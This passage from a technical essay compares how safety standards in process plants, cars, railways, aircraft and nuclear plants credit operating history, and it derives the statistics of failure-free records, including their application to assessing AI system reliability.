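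Prior use and proven in use still overlap a good deal. The same note says the main intent of prior use is to gather evidence that dangerous systematic faults are rare enough for the required safety integrity, which is nearly the definition of proven in use. The practical benefit is also similar. EEMUA's *Prior use*, a short definition from an association of industrial equipment users, presents prior use as a way to avoid IEC 61508's measures against systematic faults, given enough verifiable experience from "very similar applications".

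The main disagreement is over whether a claim needs statistical evidence. IEC 61508 requires a statistical basis for the claimed failure rate. A note in IEC 61511 says that credible reliability statistics typically need much more experience than evidence of prior use does. Rockwell Automation's *Must devices be certified for use in safety instrumented systems*, by contrast, requires failure-rate data that are documented, defensible and statistically significant, so fifteen years of satisfactory use would not be enough. Rockwell also reports that many users admit they lack such data. It sells certified equipment and so benefits from a strict requirement, but its description of users' records is believable.

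Marszal, who is on the committee, also disagrees with the note, but accuses vendors and certifiers of exaggerating the amount required. As a shortcut, the Kenexis podcast suggests that the combined operating time of a plant's devices should at least equal the average time to dangerous failure used in its calculations. If that figure is 100 years, 100 devices running for one year would be enough.

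The shortcut is more lenient than it sounds, because if the true average time between failures is exactly 100 years, there is still a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 100 device-years. A clean record of that length therefore supports the assumption with about 63 per cent confidence. The first edition of IEC 61511 specified at least 70 per cent confidence for failure rates taken from earlier use, which requires 120 device-years without a failure. Reaching the 95 per cent in IEC 61508's Annex D would require 300 device-years.

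Even so, many plants would struggle to satisfy Marszal's shortcut. The transmitter in the earlier calculation had 0.3 dangerous failures per million hours, or one in about 380 years, so a plant with 20 of them would need 19 years. After five years it would have 100 device-years of operation. Its engineers might reasonably conclude from this that the transmitter suits the service, but they couldn't say much about its failure rate.

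This is probably what the note means, and it makes sense for simple devices. If a solvent attacks the transmitter's seals, it will attack all 20 sets, and the plant will find out within months. Modest experience can expose that kind of mismatch between a device and its operating conditions, but not a software fault triggered once in 500 demands. Rare combinations of inputs are the main worry with AI systems, so a plant that wanted to justify an AI system by prior use would still need the statistics.

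### Cars

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Clause 14 of its Part 8, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), covers the proven-in-use argument, which lets a manufacturer reuse an existing system or component, called the candidate, based on its field record. ISO has marked this edition for revision.

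The clause limits the rate of observable incidents. An incident counts if somebody reports it to the manufacturer, the candidate caused it, and it could have led to the violation of a safety goal, such as preventing unintended braking. The limits, and the service hours needed to support them if no incident occurs, are as follows:

| Grade | Limit on incidents per hour | Hours required without an incident |
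|---|---|---|
| ASIL A | 10⁻⁷ | 12 million |
| ASIL B | 10⁻⁸ | 120 million |
| ASIL C | 10⁻⁸ | 120 million |
| ASIL D | 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 billion |

These limits are easy to confuse with the standard's targets for random hardware failures, which are ten times higher at ASIL B, C and D. A manufacturer can use a candidate provisionally while its record is still growing if it meets limits three times higher than those in the table, which cuts the ASIL D requirement to 400 million hours.

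The required hours are calculated at a confidence level of 70 per cent. In the formula, which Analog Devices reproduces, the required service time is the average time between incidents that the manufacturer wants to demonstrate, multiplied by a factor that depends on the confidence level and the number of incidents. With no incidents, the factor is 1.2 at 70 per cent confidence and 3.0 at 95 per cent. One incident roughly doubles the 70 per cent factor used for cars to 2.4, so a candidate for ASIL D would need about 2.4 billion hours.

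Despite its lower confidence level, the ASIL D rule requires 1.2 billion hours, four times the 300 million failure-free hours that IEC 61508's Annex D calls for at SIL 3 with 95 per cent confidence. If each car runs for 400 hours a year, three million cars would take a year to reach that total. A vehicle's hours count only once it has been running for longer than the average yearly operating time, so a manufacturer cannot build the record from millions of cars that are only a month old.

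Analog Devices also notes that the figures differ in meaning, because IEC 61508 applies this mathematics to systematic faults alone, while ISO 26262 counts random and systematic failures together. Under the automotive approach, engineers don't have to decide whether a failure was random or systematic, which they often cannot tell when a fault appears once on the road and never again in the workshop.

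The manufacturer has to identify any changes to the candidate and to the conditions in which it will operate, and show that they do not undermine the record. For example, if a manufacturer fits an unchanged brake controller to a heavier car, the controller's old hours may no longer be relevant. In the worked example from ISO (2012), guidance on an earlier edition, the change analysis comes after the definition of the candidate and before the target values. This order makes sense because the manufacturer has to decide which versions of the product to count before adding up their hours.

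### Railways

EN 50129 is the European standard for safety-related electronic signalling systems. It lists a high degree of confidence demonstrated by use as a verification and validation technique, which is optional where some earlier evidence is missing. For SIL 3 and SIL 4, the standard recommends one million operating hours and at least two years of experience with different equipment, along with a safety analysis and detailed documentation of changes, including minor ones.

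A signalling supplier could realistically have about 57 units in service, which would accumulate a million hours in two years of continuous running. On its own, a million hours without a failure shows only, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 per million hours. SIL 3 allows at most 1 failure per 10 million hours, and SIL 4 at most 1 per 100 million hours. The record is therefore too short by a factor of about 30 for SIL 3 and 300 for SIL 4.

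The recommendation therefore makes sense only alongside other evidence, like the field-experience figures in Part 7 of IEC 61508. The million hours was not meant as the railway industry's threshold for trusting a system.

### Aircraft

Aviation authorities accept DO-178C as a way to show that airborne software is fit for certification. It sorts software into levels by how badly a failure could affect the aircraft, and sets objectives for planning, development and verification at each level. A company using existing software can ask for credit from product service history instead of meeting every objective in the usual way. Product service history is a period of operation in a known environment during which failures were recorded.

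DO-178C does not set a required number of service hours. How much history a company needs depends on the software level, any differences between the old and new environments, the objectives the history is meant to satisfy, and the other evidence for those objectives. A company might use service history to make up for incomplete test records while still supplying the requirements and the source code. It has to describe the argument in its certification plan, so the authority can object before the company has worked on it for years.

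The US Federal Aviation Administration published a handbook on software service history in 2002, for the previous version of the document. It contains worksheets of questions on problem reporting, operation, environment and time. Time has its own worksheet because it is harder to count than it seems. A navigation computer may have power for ten hours while the function in question runs for ten minutes, and the company has to choose which to count and justify its choice. DO-254, a companion document for airborne electronic hardware, has a similar concept, which Analog Devices lists as "relevant service experience".

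### Nuclear plants

A group of nuclear regulators, originally all European, publishes a common position on licensing safety-critical software and has revised it several times. It discusses operating experience mainly for pre-existing software, such as operating systems and communication protocols not written for the reactor. The regulators treat this experience as statistical evidence that complements verification and validation.

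Their data requirements are the most detailed of any sector. The applicant must collect information about each site, including the software's configuration, the functions in use, the types of input and output signal, and the number of systems installed. It must also record the operating profile, demand rate and operating time. Error reports must include dates and severities, and the release history must list the faults each release fixed, the functions it changed and the problems still open.

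The regulators also want to know how much time has passed since the first start-up, the latest release, the last error report and the last severe error. Suppose a program has run for 20 years, but its supplier issued a new release eight months ago and a severe error followed three months later. The 20-year figure alone would be misleading, because the current release has existed for eight months and has gone only five months without a severe error.

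Demands matter especially here because a reactor protection system, like the shutdown on the pressure vessel, rarely has to act. An applicant that reports the number and types of demands shows how often the system has had to act.

### The rules side by side

| Rules | Amount of use | Similarity of conditions | Change control | Failure reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, proven in use | Enough to support the failure rate; for SIL 2, Annex D gives 3,000 demands or 30 million hours at 95% confidence | Same or sufficiently close, with analysis and tests of any difference | Record applies to one specific configuration | Adequate collection of failure data |
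| IEC 61511, prior use | No fixed figure | Similar operating environment; non-safety use may count for field devices | Specific revision number; new justification after a change | Operator's own records, often behind an approved equipment list |
| ISO 26262-8, clause 14 | 12 million to 1.2 billion hours without an incident, at 70% confidence | Analysis of changes in the conditions of use | Analysis of changes to the candidate | Incidents reported to the manufacturer that could violate a safety goal |
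| EN 50129 | One million hours and two years recommended for SIL 3 and SIL 4 | Experience with different equipment | Detailed documentation, including minor changes | Safety analysis alongside the experience |
| DO-178C | No fixed figure; depends on software level and other evidence | Relevance of the earlier operation and environment | Identified versions, with analysis of modifications | Problem reports throughout the service period |
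| Nuclear regulators' common position | No fixed figure; operating time and demands both recorded | Site data and operating profile | Full release history | Error reports with dates and severities |

The sectors differ widely in how much operating experience they require. Three give no number, and the two fixed figures for the strictest grades, in the railway and automotive standards, differ by a factor of 1,200. The figures differ partly because operating experience supplements other evidence in the railway standard, whereas in the automotive standard it has to provide most of the argument for reusing the candidate.

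The sectors agree much more closely on the other conditions. In every sector, the claimant has to know which version the record covers and what has changed since, compare the old conditions with the new ones, and have a way of learning about failures. No sector allows more hours of use to make up for a missing version history or an unreliable reporting system. This puts an AI developer with a billion uses and a new model every few months at a disadvantage, because its main asset is the amount of use, which is the requirement on which the sectors are most flexible.

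## How failure-free operation is turned into a failure rate

The failure-free records described in the last two sections had to cover 3,000 demands for SIL 2, 120 device-years for 70 per cent confidence in a plant's failure rate, and 1.2 billion hours for ASIL D. The same short formula produces all of these figures. Its assumptions are harder to satisfy than its simplicity suggests, and specialists have argued about them for decades.

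### The zero-failure formula

Suppose a product fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. In a short interval of h hours, the chance of a failure is about λh, so the chance of no failure is about 1 − λh. A record of t hours contains t/h such intervals. If a failure in one interval is no more or less likely because of what happened in the others, the chance of no failure in the whole record is 1 − λh multiplied by itself t/h times. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches:

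P(no failure in t hours) = exp(−λt)

An assessor knows t and wants λ, so the calculation has to run backwards. How high could the failure rate be before such a long clean record became implausible? The assessor picks a threshold for "implausible", called α, which is often 5 per cent. Setting exp(−λt) equal to α gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

λ = −ln(α)/t

The assessor then claims, with confidence 1 − α, that the true rate is below this limit. Since −ln(0.05) is 3.0 and −ln(0.01) is 4.6, the limit is 3.0/t at 95 per cent confidence and 4.6/t at 99 per cent. At 70 per cent it is 1.2/t, which is the source of the factor of 1.2 in the automotive standard.

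The 600 pressure transmitters in the earlier example had each run for five years, a combined 26.3 million hours. If none of them failed dangerously, the dangerous failure rate is below 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 95 per cent confidence. Doubling the failure-free hours would halve this limit, but no finite number of hours can reduce it to zero.

For a system that acts only on demand, let p be the probability of failure on each demand. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to α gives:

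p = 1 − α^(1/n) ≈ −ln(α)/n

The approximation is good when n is large, so the multipliers are again 3.0 and 4.6. After 3,000 demands without a failure, the limit at 95 per cent confidence is just under 1 in 1,000.

In classical statistics, "95 per cent confidence" that the failure rate is below a limit means that a product worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of producing such a clean record. The phrase is easily misread as a 95 per cent probability that the failure rate is below the limit. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains the difference. To get a probability for the failure rate itself, an assessor must start with prior beliefs about the product and update them with the record, so assessors with different prior beliefs can reach different conclusions from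 the same record.

### What one failure costs

Suppose one of the 600 transmitters does fail. The assessor now has to ask how high the rate could be before "one failure or none" became implausible. With a constant rate, the chance of exactly one failure is λt × exp(−λt). Adding the chance of none gives the equation for 95 per cent confidence:

(1 + λt) × exp(−λt) = 0.05

The solution is λt = 4.74, so the limit rises from 3.0/t to 4.74/t. The same method gives the multipliers for more failures:

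| Failures in the record | 70% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 3.00 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 2.44 | 4.74 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 3.62 | 6.30 | 8.41 |
| 3 | 4.76 | 7.75 | 10.05 |

The single failure raises the transmitters' limit by 58 per cent, to 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. All 600 would have to run for almost three more years without another failure to return the limit to its previous value.

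This applies only if the manufacturer leaves the fault in place. According to *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015), assessors usually have to treat a component as a different one once somebody has fixed a bug in it. The manufacturer must therefore choose between a faulty product with a long record and a presumably better one with no record. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, compare a program that runs for 10,000 hours without a failure with one that fails ten times in 10,000 hours and is repaired each time. Neither has any known defects at the end, but they would expect the second program to reveal more.

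### Why fixed faults can fail at random

A software fault causes a failure every time its trigger occurs, so describing a program with the mathematics of coin tosses may seem odd.

Software failures are usually treated as random because the inputs arrive at random. Ladkin's *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, a book chapter from 2017, illustrates this with an urn full of balls. Each ball stands for an input, and is white if the program handles that input correctly and black if it does not. The more common an input is, the more balls it has. The colours are fixed, but someone who draws a ball without looking has a definite chance of getting a black one. If they put each ball back and stir the urn before the next draw, every draw has the same chance of failure and is independent of the others, so the series is a Bernoulli process. Its counterpart in continuous time is the Poisson process,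 in which failures occur at a constant rate.

Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, make the same point about dice. The laws of mechanics determine how a die lands, so a bystander who filmed the throw could in principle compute the result before the die stopped, but everyone else has to bet according to the odds.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, is an example. One of its software faults took effect only if the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Another came from a counter that occasionally overflowed to zero, which made the software skip its safety checks. Both faults had been in the software from the start, but as Schäbe and Braband point out, the accidents would have looked random to an outsider.

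Schäbe and Braband also roughly estimate the machine's record, assuming about 50,000 treatments before the first accident in June 1985 and six accidents in the next 50,000, up to January 1987. Applied to the first 50,000, the formula would have given an upper limit of 1 accident in about 17,000 treatments, at 95 per cent confidence. The rate over the next 50,000 was about 1 in 8,000. Chance could account for some of the difference, but the software had probably changed, and nobody can rule out earlier overdoses.

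### Deriving the Poisson process from limit theorems

The urn model assumes that each output depends only on the current input. Schäbe, of the certification company TÜV Rheinland, and Braband, of Siemens, think this makes the requirements too restrictive. In their model, the program can have a memory, so its output can depend on every input since it started. A small share of the possible input histories leads to a wrong output.

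Each fault produces failures in its own pattern, and their rate need not be constant. The assessor sees only the total failures from all the faults. A theorem that the mathematician Grigelionis published in 1963 shows that when many such patterns are added together, and each contributes rarely and independently of the others, the total approaches a Poisson process whatever the individual patterns look like. Similarly, each household has its own reasons for calling an emergency number, but the calls from a whole city arrive at a fairly steady rate.

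The theorem requires that outside influences trigger the faults at random, that the faults are rare and independent, that conditions do not change over time, and that users restart the system after a failure. If these conditions hold at least approximately, engineers can use the formula without knowing anything about the program's structure. In *Two Preprints*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2022) started from a similar model, with many coding mistakes that have different trigger probabilities. HeDrew on Le Cam's theorem, which bounds the error in treating the total number of failures as Poisson. The error is small if each mistake is rarely triggered.

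One weakness is that this reasoning relies on there being many faults, and a well-tested program may contain only two or three. Schäbe and Braband offer a partial answer. If varied inputs move a program through its states more or less at random, it will rarely reach a bad one, and these events will roughly follow a Poisson process even with a single fault. But this does not help if the fault is triggered by timing, as with the hypothetical counter that overflows after 248 days. If 600 controllers with that counter all started on the same day, they would have accumulated 329 years of failure-free operation by day 200, and all of them would fail 48 days later.

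### Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions

Ladkin and Littlewood impose much stricter conditions. Inputs in the new use must have the same distribution as those in the record, because one rare input that puts the software into maintenance mode could invalidate the prediction. Every failure must be detected, including those masked by other failures. The software must also be "effectively stateless", meaning nothing left over from one use can affect the next.

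The last condition is less strict than it sounds. A controller that reacts to a fast rise in temperature has to remember earlier readings, but an engineer can split it into one part that calculates the rise and another that responds to the result. The second part needs no memory. Software that returns to the same initial state after each use also qualifies, because the engineer can treat everything that arrives between two resets as a single input. Some nuclear protection systems work this way.

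Operating systems generally don't meet the conditions for using the formula that converts failure-free hours into a failure rate. In Ladkin and Littlewood's example, a client wants to run a SIL 3 function on an operating system that has run for 100 million hours without a failure of that function. According to the formula, the failure rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour at 95 per cent confidence, which is within the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷.

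Calculating a constant failure rate from hours of operation assumes that the chance of failure in the next second is the same however long the system has been running. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, doubts this because an operating system is very unlikely to fail within microseconds of starting; otherwise nobody could use it. Ladkin admits there is probably a way around this objection, and suggests treating each run from start-up to shutdown as a single trial.

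But then the input to each trial is everything the system received during the run, in order and with its relative timing. The client would need a complete log of this input. Almost certainly no sequence occurred twice, so the record contains a tiny selection of the possible sequences. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that exactly this selection would have to recur in the new use, and they see no practical way to show that it will.

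The runs may not start from the same state. The Linux kernel leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to seed its random-number generator, so data from one run can survive into the next. There is a story that somebody once changed the kernel to clear this memory, and the generator stopped working properly.

These problems undermine the description in Annex D of IEC 61508-7 of its statistical approach as "particularly appropriate" for operating systems. In a 2016 talk on his paper with Littlewood, Ladkin called that sentence woefully misleading and complained that the annex mixed up the Bernoulli and Poisson models and had not changed since 1997. The annex's table is also ten times stricter than the SIL bands require. For SIL 2, it calls for enough demands to show a failure probability below 1 in 1,000, although the band extends to 1 in 100. Ladkin and Littlewood's table uses the upper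 end of each band. An engineer who relies on the annex's table could therefore collect ten times the necessary hours and still have no valid claim.

Their demand that the same inputs recur seems too strict. The formula needs past and future inputs to come from the same distribution, but individual inputs don't have to repeat. Similarly, a pollster doesn't have to interview the same people who will vote on election day, as long as both groups come from the same population. The problem with the operating system is that nobody could check whether two distributions of such long and complicated sequences are the same.

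Schäbe and Braband ask only for a representative environment, with conditions "at least" similar to those in the record. How similar they must be depends on the failure probability claimed, and at the rates that safety functions need, they must be close to identical. If 1 demand in 500 at the new plant is of a kind that never occurred in the record, the software might fail on every one of those demands, and the failure probability could be 0.002 higher than the estimate from the record. That would hardly matter for a claim of 1 in 10, but it would invalidate a claim of 1 in 1,000.

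### The case against software failure rates

Some engineers reject the whole approach. Littlewood defended it at length on the system safety mailing list, arguing that nobody knows when a program will next receive an input that makes it fail, and that probability is the only available way to quantify this uncertainty. Tudor (2015) replied in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* that software either works in its context or it doesn't, and that a messy world does not make its execution random. Tudor also blamed this way of thinking for wasting public money and holding back the British nuclear industry, and wanted the subject removed from the standard.

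Seven years later, Daniels and Tudor made a more detailed case. They mainly object that the formula requires the same chance of success on every run, which most software does not have. Suppose a program adds one to a counter each time it runs, and the counter returns to zero after 65,535, causing a wrong output. The program will work 65,535 times in a row and then certainly fail. Similarly, a program that cannot handle 29 February, if started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day.

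In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) replied that these examples break the method's rules and so cannot refute it. Anyone using the formula must first define a trial, including its starting state. If the program resets its memory before each trial, the counter never reaches 65,535. In the leap-year example, the date is an input, so every future date lies outside the record, and no competent statistician would have put much confidence in the prediction.

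This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it leaves a significant practical problem, because developers may not recognise every input that matters. The programmer who forgot about leap years probably did not list the date as one. Ladkin acknowledges this problem and describes a ship whose radar stopped working when researchers jammed the satellite navigation signal. The manufacturer had said that the radar did not use the signal, but one small component did.

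Daniels and Tudor also object that running a million copies of a program for an hour each is not the same as running one copy for a million hours. Ladkin considers the two equivalent once the hours have been converted into independent trials. He is right about programs that reset after every trial, but Daniels and Tudor have the stronger argument about programs that run continuously, because a million one-hour runs don't show how a program behaves after its first hour.

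Their alternative is to prove mathematically that software meets its specification, and to test it where proof is impractical. (Tudor's company, D-RisQ, sells a tool for such proofs.) They defend current aviation practice by pointing out that in nearly 30 years no airliner in passenger service has been lost because software developed to DO-178B failed to implement its requirements. This is also an argument from operating history, although it concerns a development method rather than one product.

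Rejecting failure rates altogether also leaves open whether the software is reliable enough for its purpose. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that when a safety function has a numerical target, the software in it needs one too, because the function cannot be more reliable than the software it depends on. A plant owner who needs a shutdown to work 99 times out of 100 learns little from being told that the software is either correct or incorrect.

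The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Daniels and Tudor accept that the model might suit a simple interlock with no memory, and Ladkin agrees that nobody should take figures from Annex D's table without further work. They disagree about how often the conditions hold. Ladkin thinks they very often do, and cites British rules that require statistical evaluation of the emergency systems at nuclear plants. Those systems suit the model unusually well because they have few inputs, reset fully and operate in an environment known from decades of experience.

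### What the assumptions mean for AI

AI systems have a source of randomness that conventional programs usually lack. A language model typically chooses each word by sampling from a weighted list of candidates, so it may answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. In the urn model, this means that a ball's colour can change between draws.

This does not invalidate the formula. Suppose that question i makes up a share q(i) of all questions, and that the model fails on it with probability f(i). The overall probability of failure is then:

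p = Σ q(i) × f(i)

If half the questions are easy, with 1 failure in 10,000, and half are hard, with 1 in 1,000, then p is 0.00055. The chance of n successes in a row is still (1 − p)ⁿ if the questions and the random choices are independent from one use to the next. Schäbe and Braband likewise treat random-number generators inside a program like random influences from outside. In his chapter on the urn model, Ladkin suggests splitting the program into branches at each random step, but warns that the branches could become too many to manage. An assessor who needs only the overall probability can count failures instead.

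Dependence between uses is a much more serious problem. An AI agent that misreads an instruction at the start of a job may repeat the mistake in every file it edits. Salako and Zhao analyse such runs of failures by adding a second quantity to the model: r, the probability that a failure follows a failure. If x is the overall probability of failure, the chance of n successes in a row becomes:

P(n successes) = (1 − x) × (1 − (1 − r)x/(1 − x))^(n−1)

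When r equals x, the uses are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 uses then has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 uses without a failure. If nine failures in ten are followed by another (r = 0.9), the chance rises to 74 per cent. At r = 1 it is 99.9 per cent for any number of uses, because all the uses together amount to a single test.

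An assessor seldom knows r, so Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference, which finds the least favourable conclusion consistent with the operating record and a few stated prior beliefs. In one calculation, the assessor starts with only a 5 per cent belief that successive results are positively correlated. As clean uses accumulate, the assessor's confidence in the system rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. After enough clean uses, even a system with a tiny failure probability would probably have failed if its uses were independent, so a bad system with strongly correlated results becomes the better explanation. This is the worst case that the assessor's stated beliefs allow.

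Confidence does not collapse if the system might contain no faults, because a faultless system would also run indefinitely without failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) treats this possibility as plausible for a simple nuclear protection system but not for a self-driving car, whose software relies on imperfect machine learning. For the car, a few isolated failures can eventually leave the assessor more confident than none would, because they are evidence that failures do not come in long runs.

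A large number of uses may therefore amount to far fewer independent tests. Suppose an AI agent has completed 30,000 tasks without a failure, but they came from 30 customers, each of whom repeated essentially one job 1,000 times. If the tasks were independent, the limit on the failure probability would be 1 in 10,000. For a new customer with a different job, the record is closer to 30 independent tests, and the limit is nearly 1 in 10.

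Learning during use violates a different assumption, that the probability of failure stays constant. If a model's developer updates its weights every night, or an agent saves notes and relies on them later, the system that handles the thousandth task differs from the one that handled the first. It may well be better, but the formula cannot account for the change. Statisticians have models for software whose failure rate changes, but these models generally estimate the trend from recorded failures, and a failure-free record contains none.

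The remedy for memory is to reset everything, as in a nuclear protection system. If a frozen model starts each task with no notes from earlier ones, a complete task can count as one trial, however many steps it contains. Without a reset, the trial lasts as long as the memory does, so an agent that has worked for six months from the same growing file of notes has arguably not yet completed one trial.

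## How much use is enough, and how much AI systems have

An assessor who accepts the assumptions of the zero-failure formula can calculate how long a failure-free record each SIL needs. The figures below are for the upper limit of each SIL band, as in Ladkin and Littlewood, at 95 per cent confidence, with 99 per cent figures in brackets. A unit-year is one copy of a product running for a year, or 8,760 hours.

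| SIL | Demands without a failure | Hours without a failure | The same hours in unit-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 (46) | 300,000 (460,000) | 34 (53) |
| SIL 2 | 300 (460) | 3 million (4.6 million) | 340 (530) |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 (4,600) | 30 million (46 million) | 3,400 (5,300) |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 (46,000) | 300 million (460 million) | 34,000 (53,000) |

To support a rate below one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, a product needs 300 million clean hours, or about 34,000 unit-years. The 600 pressure transmitters in the earlier example would take 57 years to reach that total. (The Annex D figures quoted earlier are ten times higher.)

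Even SIL 1 requires nearly 500,000 hours of use at 99 per cent confidence. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on software assessment, describes these hours as "hard to come by", because each one has to meet the usual conditions on version, use and failure detection.

Engineers can sometimes collect the demands by testing. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000) describes the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main part runs about 100,000 lines of code, and the original target was no more than 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Engineers tested it intensively before licensing, but not with a representative mix of demands, and the experts would support a claim of only 1 in 1,000. A re-examination of the rest of the plant's safety case showed that this was enough. Engineers did the kind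 of statistical testing needed to support 1 in 10,000 only after licensing. Supporting that figure with 99 per cent confidence takes 46,000 demands without a failure.

### The limits of observation

The strictest requirements are far beyond the range of the table. In civil aviation, the target for critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. This target is reasonable, because 1,000 aircraft with one such system each would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. But demonstrating it at 95 per cent confidence would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or 342,000 unit-years.

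Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record should mean to somebody who starts with almost no knowledge of the program. Their version of ignorance amounts to treating every failure rate λ as equally likely at the outset. After t₀ hours without a failure, each rate gets a weight proportional to exp(−λt₀), the chance that a program with that rate would have produced the record. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over these weights gives:

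P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program therefore has a 50 per cent chance of running for another 1,000 without one. It has a 91 per cent chance of lasting another 100 hours, but only a 9 per cent chance of lasting another 10,000. To have a 50 per cent chance of running for a billion hours without a failure, it must first be observed running that long without one.

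An observer with more prior knowledge can conclude more, but most of the conclusion then comes from that knowledge. In another of their examples, an observer who can test a system for only 1,000 hours wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without a failure. The observer essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, by calculating how long the tests would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, and one failure would still give only a very rough estimate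 of the rate.

Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. By the 40th failure, they had tested it for 6,380 seconds, and a statistical model predicted that it would run for another 289 seconds on average before failing again. By the 130th failure, they had tested it nearly 12 times as long, but the predicted interval was less than four times as long. The most frequent faults show up first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and removes less of the remaining risk. In some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults caused trouble only once in every 5,000 years of running.

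Systems that act rarely but take little time to test are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated the test time for a one-in-a-billion target if each test takes a tenth of a second. A flight control system that processes ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing, but a system that receives one input a day would need 1.32 years, and one that receives an input a month would need 16 days. They doubted this would help much in practice, because systems that receive inputs rarely usually take longer to process each one, and somebody still has to check the answers.

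Computers have become much faster since then, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that simulation had made very long tests feasible. They said the main doubt was now whether the simulated tests and the automatic checking of results could be trusted. They had set no fixed limit on what an assessor can establish, because it depends on the system, the budget and the other evidence, and they complained that other writers had credited them with a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. What can be established also depends on the system in the case of AI. Testing could support a much stronger claim for a model that reads dials, whose answers an engineer can check against a calibrated gauge, than for a model that gives legal advice.

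### What prior confidence buys

If observation is not enough, the rest of the confidence has to come from somewhere else, usually from design evidence. But design evidence is never certain, and the doubt can matter more than the claim. Strigini (2025), in a set of workshop slides, gives the example of an assessor who is 90 per cent sure that a system fails once in 10 million missions but allows a 10 per cent chance that the figure is really 1 in 100. The overall chance of failure is then:

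90% × 1/10,000,000 + 10% × 1/100 ≈ 1/1,000

Nearly all of that comes from the 10 per cent doubt. A clean operating record is strong evidence against the bad case, because a system that failed once in 100 missions would be very unlikely to complete 1,000 without a failure.

Ordinary Bayesian statistics is hard to apply because the assessor has to give a probability for every possible failure rate before seeing the record. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, doubt that experts can do this well. Weather forecasters and bookmakers learn to judge probabilities because they find out every day whether they were right, but a software expert sees few products in a career and seldom learns their true failure rates.

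Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In Strigini and Povyakalo's version, the assessor supplies only P, the probability that the software contains no dangerous faults at all. If it does contain faults, it fails on each demand with some unknown probability q. After n clean demands, the chance of m more is:

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The assessor then uses whichever value of q makes this chance lowest. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that no other set of beliefs with the same P would make it lower.

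Suppose the controller in the pressure vessel's shutdown system has handled 3,000 demands across many plants without a failure, and the assessor wants to know whether it will handle the next 3,000 as well. The assessor gives the controller a 50 per cent chance of being free of dangerous faults.

| If faulty, the controller fails on | Chance that a faulty controller would pass 3,000 demands | Resulting chance that the next 3,000 are clean |
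|---|---|---|
| 1 demand in 100 | Almost none | Almost 100% |
| 1 demand in 3,400 | 41% | 83% |
| 1 demand in 1 million | 99.7% | 99.9% |

The worst case is a fault rare enough to have escaped notice but common enough to cause a failure soon. A controller that fails on 1 demand in 100 would have failed long ago, and one that fails on 1 in a million probably won't fail in the next 3,000 either. Even in the worst case, the assessor can claim at least an 83 per cent chance of another 3,000 demands without failure, compared with 50 per cent when assuming ignorance.

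When the future period is as long as the past one, the worst case simplifies to 2√P / (1 + √P), where P is the assessor's prior confidence that the software has no faults. A prior confidence of 90 per cent gives 97 per cent, 10 per cent gives 48 per cent, and 1 per cent gives 18 per cent. If the assessor is certain the software has faults, the method gives no assurance.

The formula works best for systems that will face few demands. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a protection system that will meet 100 demands in its lifetime and has already passed 1,000 representative tests. With a prior confidence of 90 per cent, the formula gives at least a 99.6 per cent chance that the system will never fail. A prior confidence of 50 per cent still gives 97 per cent.

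For a small program, the prior might come from a mathematical proof or from a series of earlier products by the same team that never showed a fault. Neither is available for a large neural network. The assessor can instead state a probability that the failure rate is below some very small number, and the mathematics is much the same. That probability also needs evidence, though, and AI developers have little to offer.

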